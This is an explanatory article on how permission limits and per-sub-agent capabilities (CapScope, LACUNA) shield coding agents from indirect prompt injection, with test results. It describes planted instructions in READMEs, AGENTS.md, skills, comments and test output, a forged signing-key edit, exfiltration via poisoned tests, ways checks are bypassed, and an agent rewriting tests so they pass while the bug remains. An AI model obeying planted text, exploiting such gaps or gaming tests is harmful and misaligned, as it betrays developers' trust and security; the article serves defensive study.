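# Permission limits for coding agents: effects on task completion and on injected side effects

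## Why a fix needs access, and how planted text misuses it

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop. Developers use these agents to fix bugs, add features and run test suites, often without watching each step. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, the commands usually run with the developer's own permissions. The agent can therefore do roughly what the developer could, such as change the developer's files, start any installed program or open a network connection.

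Repairing even a small bug takes some of this access. But the agent also reads text from people other than its user, and a sentence planted in a repository can lead it to misuse that access. Permission limits are one response, restricting what the agent may write, run and contact regardless of what the model has read. The limits must be tight enough to block the planted action but loose enough to allow the repair, and only tests can show whether such a setting exists.

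### The agent loop

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. It combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

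The model never accesses files directly. It outputs proposed actions and the harness carries them out, so a check in the harness can block an action before it happens.

The same design puts trusted and untrusted text into one stream. In Bolin's example, the model requests the contents of a README, and the harness adds the file's text to the list that already holds the user's request. Each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so the README stays in the prompt for the rest of the task unless the harness condenses a long conversation. Codex labels messages with the roles system, developer, user and assistant, in descending order of priority. These roles indicate how much weight each message should have, but whether it gets that weight depends on the model.

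*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why labels of this sort cannot be relied on heavily. Its author, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor enters a database command in a form field. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, because a database engine processes the two differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, without any such separation. Training a model to rank instructions, or marking the untrusted passages, makes an attack less likely to work, but David C doubts that anything will rule it out.

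### Where the planted text sits

Indirect prompt injection is the planting of instructions in material that an agent will read, by someone with no direct access to the agent. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, count three inputs to a coding session as trusted: the user's request, the system prompt that the developer configured, and the user's private settings. Whatever comes from the repository or from a command's output falls on the other side of the line, where they name five carriers:

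- the README, which any contributor can edit and which the agent opens on demand
- an agent instruction file such as AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically
- a skill file, a template of instructions for some recurring kind of job
- a comment or docstring in source code, which arrives along with the code around it
- tool output, meaning whatever a command prints, including the messages from a test run

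NVIDIA also lists pull requests, git histories and replies from external tool servers as possible sources of planted text. Tool output is hard to guard against because the text may not exist in the repository until the command runs, and an agent fixing a failing test has to run the test.

An injected side effect is an action that the agent carries out because of planted text and that the assigned task did not need.

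### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A planted instruction would do no harm if the agent had no power to act on it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens when the right person walks up. For example, a Unix program asks to open a file by name and presents no credential for that request. A coding agent under ambient authority has all its user's access, so it only has to name a file or command to act on it.

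Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* is the classic account of what goes wrong. It is a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system folder and gave it a licence to write there so that it could record usage statistics in a file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had a licence to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

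Every line of the compiler was correct, but it had authority from two sources, the licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one a given write should use. It was a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Checking file names was a poor remedy, because users sometimes had good reason to send output to another folder, and programmers would have had to revise the check for every new sensitive file. Hardy preferred capabilities, each of which identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

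A coding agent repeats the pattern. As Bouras and colleagues describe it, the harness has the user's privileges, and the model chooses the names on which those privileges act. The problem is harder to fix than it was at Tymshare, where engineers could redesign the compiler. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to put deterministic safeguards around its actions, in addition to trying to keep malicious text out. In research on coding agents, the word "capability" has a looser sense than Hardy's. It means a specific permission, such as writing under one folder, that the harness holds and checks outside the model. The model still refers to files by plain names, but the harness also needs a matching permission to act on them.

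### What the limits restrict, and where they act

A writable root is a folder under which the agent may create or change files, while the system blocks writes elsewhere. NVIDIA treats a block on writes outside the project folder as mandatory. Some files in a user's home folder, such as the shell's start-up file, run automatically, so a write there can take effect long after the agent has stopped. NVIDIA would also block changes to the agent's own configuration files, even inside the project. But if the repair needs write access to the source code, a writable root also allows a planted edit to another source file in the same folder.

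An executable allowlist names the programs the agent may run, sometimes with the arguments it may use. It blocks many planted requests, but how many depends on the entries. For example, an entry that allows the Python interpreter with any arguments lets the agent run every Python script in the repository.

Limits on egress, the network traffic that leaves the agent's environment, are meant to prevent data theft and remote control of the machine. They do not prevent side effects that stay on the disk.

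Developers can enforce these limits in the harness before a call, or in the operating system during it. The harness has the tool's name, its arguments and the identity of the agent that issued the call, so its rules can be quite specific. It can also return a refusal to the model with a reason. Once a command has started, however, NVIDIA notes that the harness can't monitor or control the processes that the command launches. An operating-system limit covers every process in the sandbox. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, the child processes of a shell command inherit its restrictions. But the operating system receives only a process and a path, without the context needed to distinguish the write that repairs the bug from a planted write to the file next to it.

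Coverage can also differ between tools. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that the operating-system sandbox applies to shell commands and their child processes but not to the built-in file-reading tool, which falls under the harness's permission rules.

Test runs show the gap between a harness check and a process sandbox. A harness that approves a program also allows its transitive effects, meaning whatever the program does in turn. Pytest, a widely used test runner for Python, imports a project's modules to test them, and importing a Python module executes it. Approving pytest therefore allows any code in those modules to run, which is why Bouras and colleagues say that a process sandbox remains necessary alongside their own harness check. Removing pytest from the allowlist would close the gap, but the agent could then no longer check its own repair.

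Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, measured how often this happens when nothing restrains the agent. They planted code in the build configuration or test files of 20 real repositories and counted an attack as successful when a mock server received a secret from the agent's container. With Codex running GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, the attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked for the test suite to be run and in 8.6% when the user asked for a bug fix. The agent warned its user in only 9.4% of the test-suite runs. Other agents did better. In a smaller comparison, attacks on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 12.2% of the time on the same kind of task. But running tests was consistently the riskiest task or close to it. *SkillHarm* (2026) reports that agents also often run a skill's helper scripts without inspecting them.

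These test files carried planted code more than planted instructions, so the model only had to run the tests to trigger the code. An allowlist that included the test runner would have let them run. Blocking outbound network traffic in the operating system should have kept the secret from leaking, but this is an inference, since Zhu and colleagues left permission settings out of their experiments.

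### A one-line bug

Take an invented project that calculates postage. Parcels of 20 kilograms or more should pay a surcharge, but `src/postage.py` applies it only when the weight is greater than 20. A parcel of exactly 20 kilograms escapes, and a test in `tests/test_postage.py` fails. The user tells the agent to fix the bug. The repair adds one character, turning `>` into `>=`, and it needs the following access:

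- reading `src/postage.py` and `tests/test_postage.py`
- running pytest, once to reproduce the failure and once to confirm the repair
- writing to `src/postage.py`
- writing temporary files, if the test suite creates any

It needs no network and no other program.

Now suppose someone has added a line to the README with an instruction to run `scripts/rebuild_catalogue.py` before finishing any repair. The script is a legitimate part of the project that rewrites the price catalogue, but it has nothing to do with the postage bug. When the agent opens the README for background, the line enters the prompt, and the model may propose the command.

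Under ambient authority, the harness runs the script. An allowlist that contains only pytest stops it, but one with a general entry for Python lets it start. Once the script is running, a writable root at `src/` helps only if the operating system enforces it. The script writes to the catalogue directly, so a harness check on the file-editing tool doesn't apply, but an operating-system limit blocks the write. An egress block has no effect because the script works offline.

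Limits can also be too strict. If the writable root covers only `tests/`, the system refuses the edit to `src/postage.py`. This is a false denial, a refusal of an action that the task needed. False denials caused two failed repairs in the 300-run test of CapScope, a permission system built by Bouras and colleagues. A false denial doesn't always make the task fail, since the model may find another permitted route. It may also find a bad one. With only `tests/` open to it, the agent could rewrite the test so that the suite passes but the bug remains. Repairs can also fail without a denial, because models misread bugs as well.

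A run of the postage task can end in four ways:

| | Catalogue script did not run | Catalogue script ran |
|---|---|---|
| **Bug fixed** | Clean completion | Repair with an injected side effect |
| **Bug not fixed** | No repair, no side effect | Side effect without a repair |

A run is a clean completion if the agent finishes the assigned task and no injected side effect occurs. If the agent finishes the task but a side effect also occurs, the user could easily miss it, since the tests pass and the agent reports success. A run with no side effect and no finished task can make a defence look better than it is, because an agent that isn't allowed to do anything has a perfect security record. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) therefore also measures task completion in the attacked runs, to separate defences that block the attack while the agent still finishes the task from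 those that block it by "paralysing the agent".

### Why two separate rates are not enough

Evaluations commonly give a success rate and an attack rate. Let S be the share of runs that finish the task, A the share with an injected side effect, and J the share with both. The share of clean completions is then

C = S − J

and S and A do not fix J. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of S and A, and it cannot be smaller than S + A − 1, so all that follows from the two rates is

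max(0, S − A) ≤ C ≤ min(S, 1 − A).

If 100 runs of the postage task produce 70 repairs and 30 side effects, between 40 and 70 runs fix the bug without a side effect. The number is 40 if every side effect occurs in a run that fixes the bug, and 70 if every one occurs in a failed run. It would be about 49 (70% of 70) if repairs and side effects were independent, but they probably are not, because an agent that gets further into a task reads more files and runs more commands, which gives it more chances to encounter planted material. In one pair of runs that Zhu and colleagues traced, the agent ran six test commands after a fuller request but only two after a terse one, and the shorter run stopped before it reached the planted code.

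They also counted clean completions directly and reported them as the Safe-Useful Rate. The table below gives all figures as percentages. The possible range comes from the inequality above, and the other figures are theirs.

| Task | Success | Attack | Possible range for clean completion | Measured clean completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the project | 73.4 | 24.9 | 48.5–73.4 | 50.0 |
| Run the tests | 68.7 | 45.5 | 23.2–54.5 | 34.9 |
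| Fix a bug | 48.3 | 8.6 | 39.7–48.3 | 44.7 |
| Add a feature | 45.8 | 14.8 | 31.0–45.8 | 36.7 |

Clean completion for project set-up is almost at the bottom of its range because nearly every successful attack there came in a run that also completed the task. For bug fixes, fewer than half did. Running tests is 20 points ahead of bug fixing on success but 10 points behind on clean completion. The absolute rates deserve some caution because, for runs without added skills or rules, the paper gives a success rate of 64.3% in one place and 36.8% in another, with the same attack rate in both.

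Published figures are also easy to misread because papers use the same name for different measures. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for prompt injection against agents, defined "utility under attack" as the share of attacked cases in which the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects, which is clean completion. *TraceGrant* (2026) uses the same name for the share of attacked runs in which the legitimate task is completed, with or without a side effect. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) properly calculates the overlap J by matching the two judgments case by case instead of multiplying the totals. But subtracting its J from its success rate S does not give clean completions, because S is based on 84 cases per configuration and J on 108.

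## CapScope: separate permissions for each sub-agent

Some coding agents divide a job among several model sessions. An orchestrator plans the work and starts sub-agents, each with its own prompt and history, to run the tests or edit the code. If they all share one set of permissions, the sub-agent that runs the tests can also edit source files because another sub-agent needs to. CapScope, the system that Bouras and colleagues built, gives each sub-agent its own set. A sub-agent may still follow planted instructions, but the harness blocks any resulting call that the sub-agent lacks permission to make.

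The implementation runs on Pi, an open-source toolkit for building coding agents, without changing Pi's code. Pi gives the model four tools: `read`, `write`, `edit` and `bash`, which runs a shell command. CapScope's extension inspects each call before Pi runs it, then either allows the call or blocks it and returns the reason to the model. Another harness could host the same design if its hooks could block calls as well as observe them, and if it kept separate state for each session.

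### A ceiling set before the agent reads anything

A session starts with a preflight, a separate model call that receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders. The model uses these to predict which files and commands the whole task will need, and which of them the orchestrator will need for its own calls.

Deterministic code on the host validates the prediction and compiles it into two sets of permissions. The task-wide ceiling limits what any sub-agent can receive. The orchestrator's operational store limits what the orchestrator itself can do, and it may be read-only. The host freezes both sets and keeps them outside the model's context, where the model can neither read nor change them.

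In the postage example, the preflight would receive the request and file names such as `src/postage.py`, `tests/test_postage.py` and `README.md`. A sensible ceiling would allow reads throughout the project, writes to `src/postage.py`, and pytest. The planted line about the catalogue script can't affect the choice of ceiling, because the preflight receives the README's name but not its text.

To delegate a subtask, the orchestrator makes a tool call with the sub-agent's role, the subtask and the requested permissions. The host first adds any permissions that the role needs but the request omits, such as a test command for the sub-agent that runs tests. It then removes every permission that the ceiling does not cover. The sub-agent starts in a separate process with the remaining permissions.

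### What a capability covers

A capability in CapScope is a pair, written Cap[e, φ]. Here e is an effect type (Read, Write or Exec) and φ is a predicate, a function that returns true or false when applied to a tool call's arguments. For a call to tool t with arguments a, let eff(t) be the tool's effect type. The capability covers the call when

eff(t) = e and φ(a) = true.

Both `write` and `edit` have the effect type Write, so one capability can cover both.

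For reads and writes, φ tests whether a path lies within an approved folder π:

φ(p) = within(canon(p), π).

The function `canon` converts the path to its real location before the comparison by resolving `..` (the parent folder) and symbolic links (file-system entries that point somewhere else). Without this step, `src/../.env` would seem to lie under `src/`, although the file is outside that folder. A link inside `src/` to the user's private keys would cause the same problem. Anthropic describes a similar check in Claude Code, where an allow rule applies only if both the requested path and its real location match. Claude Code's file tools also confirm, when they open the file, that the path still leads to the approved location.

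For shell commands the predicate is

φ(s) = allowed_A(parse(s)),

where A is a list of approved command beginnings. The parser rejects command substitution, in which the shell runs one command to produce part of another. It splits a compound command into its pieces, removes redirections, and returns each piece as a list consisting of the program and its arguments. Every piece must then be a recognised read or navigation command, such as `ls` or `grep`, or begin with an entry in A. The table applies this definition to some invented commands when A contains only `pytest`.

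| Command | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `pytest tests/test_auth.py` | Allowed | It begins with `pytest` |
| `pytest && ls tests` | Allowed | Both pieces pass |
| `pytest && python scripts/rebuild_catalogue.py` | Refused | The second piece matches nothing |
| `pytest $(python choose_tests.py)` | Refused | It contains a substitution |
| `python -m pytest` | Refused | It begins with `python` |
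| `grep -h KEY tests/data.txt > src/auth/keys.py` | Allowed | The parser drops the redirection and checks only `grep` |

Claude Code also checks compound commands piece by piece and requires approval for every part, according to Anthropic's documentation. Bouras and colleagues nonetheless present this check as a difference from deployed tools, which they describe as matching patterns against a whole command. Anthropic also warns that patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments are fragile. For instance, a rule that allows `curl` only for GitHub addresses doesn't match a GitHub request with an option before the address.

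An unexpected spelling of a command can get past a list of forbidden commands, but CapScope refuses it because it isn't on the list of permitted commands. `python -m pytest` is a common way to run the same tests, so refusing it would be a false denial, although the model could recover by trying the shorter form.

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. A redirection sends a command's output to a file, so this `grep` command would let a sub-agent without the Write capability write to the source tree. Bouras and colleagues rely on a process sandbox to handle redirections. Claude Code's permission rules are stricter here because they apply to the target of a redirection as if the agent had edited that file directly.

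### Minting, deriving and invoking

Three rules govern how permissions enter the system, pass between agents and take effect. D is the limit on what an agent may delegate, Σ is the store that governs the agent's own calls, and ctx is its context, the text the model has received so far.

**Mint** creates authority. A trusted host policy P takes the trusted preflight input I and returns a set of capabilities C, which the host adds to the ceiling:

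if P(I) = C, then ⟨D; ctx⟩ → ⟨D ∪ C; ctx⟩.

A new session starts with D empty, so after the preflight the ceiling is exactly C. The orchestrator's own store is a subset of C.

**Derive** narrows authority for a sub-agent. One capability is no broader than another, written c′ ≼ c, if both have the same effect type and every argument that c′ accepts is also one that c accepts. Given a set of requested capabilities C′, the sub-agent receives

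Σ_sub = {c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ≼ c for some c ∈ D}.

Permission to write under `src/` can therefore be narrowed to permission to write `src/parser.py`, but never the reverse. The rule either keeps a request in full or drops it. If the orchestrator requests write access to the entire project and the ceiling covers only `src/`, the rule drops the request, whereas a rule that trimmed requests would have allowed writes under `src/`.

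**Invoke** runs a tool. If Σ contains some Cap[e, φ] with eff(t) = e and φ(a) true, the harness executes the call and appends its output o to the context:

⟨Σ; ctx⟩ → ⟨Σ; ctx · o⟩.

Otherwise the harness refuses. The store Σ is the same on both sides of the arrow. Reading a poisoned file changes the context and may change what the model proposes next, but it does not add to the agent's permissions.

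Together, the rules give the guarantee because every call that runs has a matching capability in the caller's store, every capability in a sub-agent's store came through Derive, and any capability Derive can issue traces back to a Mint. The guarantee holds only if the harness checks every call and the predicates are correct.

A sub-agent can delegate only from its own store, but the orchestrator delegates from the task-wide ceiling. The orchestrator can therefore give a sub-agent permission to write files even if it cannot write files itself.

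Other researchers have also proposed narrowing permissions at each handover. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of authorization in multi-agent systems, describes a scheme in which a model drafts the policy for the next agent and deterministic code discards any field that would widen permissions. When branches of the work rejoin, the code keeps the stricter limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the general approach as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a settled consensus.

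### The planted signing key

Bouras and colleagues illustrate the case for separate permissions with a developer who asks for a repair to the failing tests of an authentication module. The preflight produces a ceiling with three capabilities:

- reading anything in the project
- writing anything under `src/`
- running `pytest` or `mypy src/`, a type checker applied to the source folder

The orchestrator assigns the test run to a sub-agent called the runner and later assigns the edit to another called the patcher. The runner has permission to read under `tests/` and to run pytest, but it has no Write capability.

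An attacker has tampered with a test fixture, a file that sets up data for the tests. When the runner executes the suite, the output includes a fake notice from the project's build system that the signing key has changed, with a new value to write into `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker knows that value and can use it to forge login tokens once it is in the code. The runner's model treats the notice as genuine and proposes the edit.

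| The runner proposes | Fixed list of forbidden actions | One policy for the whole task | CapScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading `tests/test_auth.py` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Running `pytest tests/test_auth.py` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writing the new key to `src/auth/keys.py` | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

A fixed list of forbidden actions covers familiar hazards such as `.env` files, `sudo` and `curl`. This edit involves none of them, only an ordinary source file. A policy written for the task is tighter, but it still has to let the patcher work. If G is the shared policy, avoiding false denials requires

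G ⊇ (what the runner needs) ∪ (what the patcher needs).

When sub-agents share one permission store, every sub-agent, including the runner that reads the poisoned output, holds every permission in G. CapScope gives each sub-agent its own store, so the patcher can have the write permission while the runner does not. In the 300-run test, the planted action took effect in 33 of 75 runs under a shared task-specific policy and in 3 of 75 under CapScope.

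The example depends on a broad grant. If the ceiling had named only the file with the bug, such as `src/auth/login.py`, even a shared policy would have blocked the write to `keys.py`. But the preflight has to set the ceiling before anyone has read the code, and file names alone may not show which source file has the bug. A planted edit could also target the file that needs the repair. A shared policy can't block that edit without blocking the repair, but CapScope can if the runner proposes the edit.

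Separate stores help only if the agent that reads the planted text lacks the permission the attack needs. If the notice had been in a comment under `src/auth/`, the patcher might have read it while holding permission to write there. An agent that does the whole job in one session gains nothing from the split, because its single store has to hold every permission the job needs.

There is also an argument for one shared policy. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system that checks tool calls against generated rules, supports both shared and separate policies. Its test with a coordinator and six sub-agents used a single policy because all of them acted for the same user. That policy stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. Sharing a policy makes sense when no part of the task needs the planted action, since a tight policy already excludes it. The argument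 is weaker for code repair, where the damaging action and the requested one can both be edits to source files, and where sub-agents serving the same user don't all read the same untrusted text.

Existing tools offer part of this separation. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, reports that the open-source agent OpenCode gives its sub-agents different tools according to their role. Its planning sub-agent cannot use the editing tools on most paths but still has `bash`, which can also change files. Anthropic's Claude Code also lets developers restrict each sub-agent's tools, with the same caveat about `bash`. A rule that denies a particular command applies to both the main conversation and the sub-agents. To limit one sub-agent's commands separately, developers can attach a hook, a script that inspects each call the sub-agent makes.

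### Freezing and false denials

Because the permission ceiling is frozen, an attacker has to influence the choice of ceiling before the attacker's text has appeared. If the harness instead revised permissions during the task, an attacker could use a planted notice to request a new permission, and the request would arrive through the same channel as real information about what the task needs.

But for some tasks, the agent can't tell which permissions it needs until it starts reading. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The agent can't know until it opens the email that the list involves posting a message to Slack. A coding equivalent would be a request to follow the steps in an upgrade guide. Permissions set in a preflight based on the guide's name, without its steps, would be a guess, and if that guess is too narrow, the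 harness will refuse legitimate work.

Progent lets a model propose a new policy as information arrives. A logic solver compares the new policy with the current one. If the new policy permits nothing that the current one forbids, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval.

The same experiments suggest that a fixed policy can block most attacks. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases with no defence and in 2.5% with the initial policy left unchanged, while the agent completed ordinary tasks at about the same rate. With updates switched on and every expansion approved automatically, the attack success rate was 1.0% and task completion was somewhat better than under the fixed policy. However, these were office tasks such as banking, email and travel booking, and many stated their goal clearly in the request. Bug reports often describe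 a symptom and leave the agent to find the file. Bouras and colleagues expect omissions to be more common in large refactors and dependency migrations, which they did not test.

In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark that measures how well models make this kind of prediction, which they call permission-boundary inference. The model receives an instruction and a terminal environment and must state which files the agent may read, write or execute. CapScope's preflight has less information because it never sees the contents of files.

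CapScope handles a false denial by asking the user. Suppose the postage surcharge depended on a limit in `config/limits.toml`, which the preflight had left out. The harness could show the user the refused write, and the user could approve that one capability. The approval is formally a new Mint, made outside the conversation, and the model can't approve its own request. Bouras and colleagues switched approval off in their tests, so they have no data on how often users would see such requests or how well users would judge them.

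Whoever approves a request can also make mistakes. The runner's attempt to replace the signing key, for example, would produce a request with a plausible explanation. Shi and colleagues warn that a user who approves the wrong expansion weakens the guarantee. In their tests, careful human review of the initial policy and every expansion reduced successful attacks to zero, but a developer in a hurry may be less careful.

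In Claude Code, if a user approves a background sub-agent's request for the session, the approval applies to the whole session, not only to that sub-agent, which undoes some of the separation between agents. CapScope's Mint rule adds the approved capability to the task ceiling, so the orchestrator could later pass it to other sub-agents. None of CapScope's three rules withdraws a permission, whereas PORTICO, another research system, grants permissions on request and withdraws them afterwards.

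### What the design leaves open

Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope limits which actions an agent can take but does not make the permitted ones safe. A grant may be wider than the subtask needs, for example a whole folder when one file would do. Planted text can also influence which subtask the orchestrator chooses, and therefore which permissions it grants. In the signing-key example, the blocked runner may report the requested edit to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator acts on the report, it can start a patcher with instructions to restore the key. The write is within the ceiling, so Derive would grant it and Invoke would run it. The attack now has to mislead two models instead of one, which makes it harder but still possible.

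Transitive effects remain as well. When the runner starts pytest, a malicious fixture could write to `keys.py` directly without any help from the model.

CapScope also doesn't keep files secret. A Read capability controls the `read` tool, but the command check also allows `grep`, `find` and `ls`, which can inspect paths outside the approved folder. A runner restricted to `tests/` could search the rest of the disk with `grep`. Claude Code's rules for reading files have a related gap, because they don't apply to a recursive `grep` that doesn't name the protected file. Bouras and colleagues recommend a sandbox that restricts each command's file access. Even this wouldn't stop an agent from copying a secret it is allowed to read into a file it is allowed to write.

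The preflight has a weak point because it uses file names from the repository, which CapScope otherwise treats as untrusted. A contributor could choose a name that reads as an instruction, and this could affect the ceiling, which is set during the preflight. Bouras and colleagues did not evaluate attacks through file names.

### LACUNA: permissions as values in a program

In CapScope, the model writes a path as plain text and the host looks for a matching permission. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the permission part of the program. A developer writes a call such as `agent[String]("summarise the test")` in Scala, a programming language with strict types. When execution reaches the call, a model writes Scala code to carry it out. The compiler checks that code in the context of the surrounding program before any of it runs.

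A capability here is an ordinary value, such as a file handle, and code can perform the associated effect only if it can refer to that value. The variables in scope at the call are therefore the agent's permissions. This is close to Hardy's meaning of "capability", in which the thing that identifies a file also authorises its use. The compiler also tracks where capabilities go, so generated code can use a file handle inside the block that supplies it but cannot return a function that keeps the handle for later.

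The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one demonstration, the model wrote code to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and then return text where the program expected a number. The compiler rejected all of it, so the balance stayed at 100. CapScope checks calls one at a time, so earlier calls have already taken effect when it refuses a later one.

Types can also address the secrecy problem. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrap sensitive data in a container that accepts only functions holding no capabilities. Generated code can process the contents but cannot write them to a file or send them over a network. LACUNA uses the same container.

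The model has to write valid Scala, which makes tasks harder to complete. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of tasks through LACUNA and 90.0% through ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par", which understates a 14-point gap. With a smaller model, the compiler rejected 89% of the generated code in one part of the benchmark. Protection was strong but not complete. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high. As with CapScope, an attacker can still misuse a capability that the task legitimately grants, so the developer has to keep the scope narrow.

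Zhao and colleagues did not test LACUNA on code repository repairs, which require running external programs. They recommend a restricted language mode that prevents generated code from launching such programs directly. A developer could supply pytest as an approved function, but would still need a process sandbox to contain the effects of any code pytest runs.

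## CapScope tested on 300 repair runs

Bouras and colleagues ran their test in May 2026 on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing pytest suite. The bugs are small, like the one in the postage example: an off-by-one error in a date range, a wrong comparison in a fee calculation, a report that looks up the wrong field, an index with a case-sensitive lookup, and a discount on the wrong branch of a condition.

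Each project had one injected instruction, which appeared, in separate runs, in each of the five carriers described earlier, from the README to the pytest output. The instruction was to run one of the project's own utilities or write to a project file. A developer might want either action in other maintenance work, but none of the repairs needed it. Each action left a marker on disk that the repair alone never produces. Four permission settings, five projects, five carriers and three trials of each combination gave 300 runs, or 75 per setting.

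Every run used the same workflow. An orchestrator diagnosed the problem and delegated the work, a runner executed the failing tests, a patcher edited the source, and a verifier ran the suite again. This repeated until the tests passed or the run ended. Every agent used Alibaba's qwen3.5-flash, and no person was available to approve refused actions. For each run, the researchers checked the disk, rather than relying on the agent's report, to record whether the final test suite passed and whether the marker existed.

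### The baselines and the totals

Three baselines represent weaker forms of control. Ambient authority had no checks. The static policy used Pi's permission gate to enforce a fixed list of forbidden actions, like the one in the signing-key example. The shared task policy was tighter and applied to all four agents. The system generated it from the user's task and a cleaned-up outline of the project before any agent had read the planted text. Every setting allowed reads throughout the repository by default, so the comparison is about writes and commands.

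| Setting | Bug fixed | Injected side effect | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 72 of 75 | 47 of 75 | 145 s |
| Static policy | 70 of 75 | 46 of 75 | 140 s |
| Shared task policy | 68 of 75 | 33 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 68 of 75 | 3 of 75 | 316 s |

The static policy made almost no difference, because its list of well-known dangerous commands doesn't include a project's own scripts and source files. The shared task policy prevented some side effects by removing operations that the repair didn't need. CapScope had 30 fewer side effects than the shared task policy.

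Most of this reduction came from the harness blocking calls. According to CapScope's log, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness let it through in only three. Blocking may not explain the whole reduction, because the model also proposed the action less often under CapScope. Under ambient authority the action took effect in 47 runs, so the model must have proposed it in at least 13 more runs than under CapScope. Chance and the way CapScope sets up its sub-agents could each account for some of that difference.

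### Which carriers got through

The next table compares CapScope with the strongest baseline, with 15 runs behind each count.

| Carrier | Usual first reader | Side effects, shared task policy | Side effects, CapScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| README | Orchestrator | 7 | 0 |
| AGENTS.md | Orchestrator | 11 | 3 |
| Skill file | Orchestrator | 7 | 0 |
| Source comment | Whichever agent reads the code | 4 | 0 |
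| Test output | Runner or verifier | 4 | 0 |

The signing-key example, in which a false notice in the test output misleads a runner, belongs in the last row. That row accounts for only four of the 30 prevented side effects. Another 22 came from the README, AGENTS.md and skill files, which the orchestrator normally reads. Under the shared policy, the orchestrator has the patcher's write permission, although its job in this workflow is to coordinate. CapScope can limit it to read access. The separation between the orchestrator and the agents it directs probably mattered most here, though the paper focuses more on the separation between runner and patcher.

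Even if the runs were independent, finding no side effects in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%.

### How many runs were clean

The paper reports separate totals for repairs and side effects, but not how many runs had both. Applying the inequality for clean completions to these totals still gives a fairly narrow range.

| Setting | At least | At most | Share of 75 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
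| Ambient authority | 72 − 47 = 25 | 75 − 47 = 28 | 33–37% |
| Static policy | 70 − 46 = 24 | 75 − 46 = 29 | 32–39% |
| Shared task policy | 68 − 33 = 35 | 75 − 33 = 42 | 47–56% |
| CapScope | 68 − 3 = 65 | 68 | 87–91% |

For CapScope the number of repairs sets the upper limit, since 72 runs had no side effect but only 68 fixed the bug.

CapScope and the shared task policy fixed the same number of bugs, but CapScope's lowest possible figure is 23 runs above the shared task policy's highest. Ambient authority fixed the most bugs. All 72 of its repairs passed the tests, but at least 44 came with an action that nobody had asked for.

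### Seven failed repairs

CapScope's seven failures had different causes. In two runs, the preflight left out permission to write to the source file that needed the repair, and nobody could add it after the patcher started because approval was switched off.

In two other runs, the ceiling did include the permission, but the agent that needed it did not have it. The runner proposed the correct edit, but the harness blocked it because the runner had no Write capability. The workflow never passed the edit to a patcher that could have made it.

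Bouras and colleagues treat these two as delegation failures and attribute only the first two to a ceiling that was too narrow. That is accurate about the ceiling but slightly understates the failures caused by the design. The task needed the refused edit, and the runner could have made it under ambient authority. Splitting permissions between agents makes this kind of failure possible, so a fair estimate of the repairs lost to CapScope's restrictions is four.

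The remaining three runs fixed the bug and ended with passing tests, but they were scored as failures because they reached the 900-second session limit. Counting them as repairs, CapScope fixed 71 of the 75 projects. That figure isn't comparable with the 72 for ambient authority, because the paper doesn't break down the baselines' failures in the same way, and some of those runs may also have fixed the bug but timed out.

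### The three attacks that landed

All three side effects under CapScope came through AGENTS.md. The harness loads this file automatically, so its text can reach the orchestrator before any delegation.

Bouras and colleagues trace them to the two weaknesses already described: grants wider than the subtask needs, and planted text that influences the orchestrator's choice of subtask. In the second case, the orchestrator may not have to request the permission, because the host can add it while filling in what the sub-agent's role seems to require. Both routes work only if the action is within the ceiling. The final check can't stop the action, because the sub-agent holds the permission.

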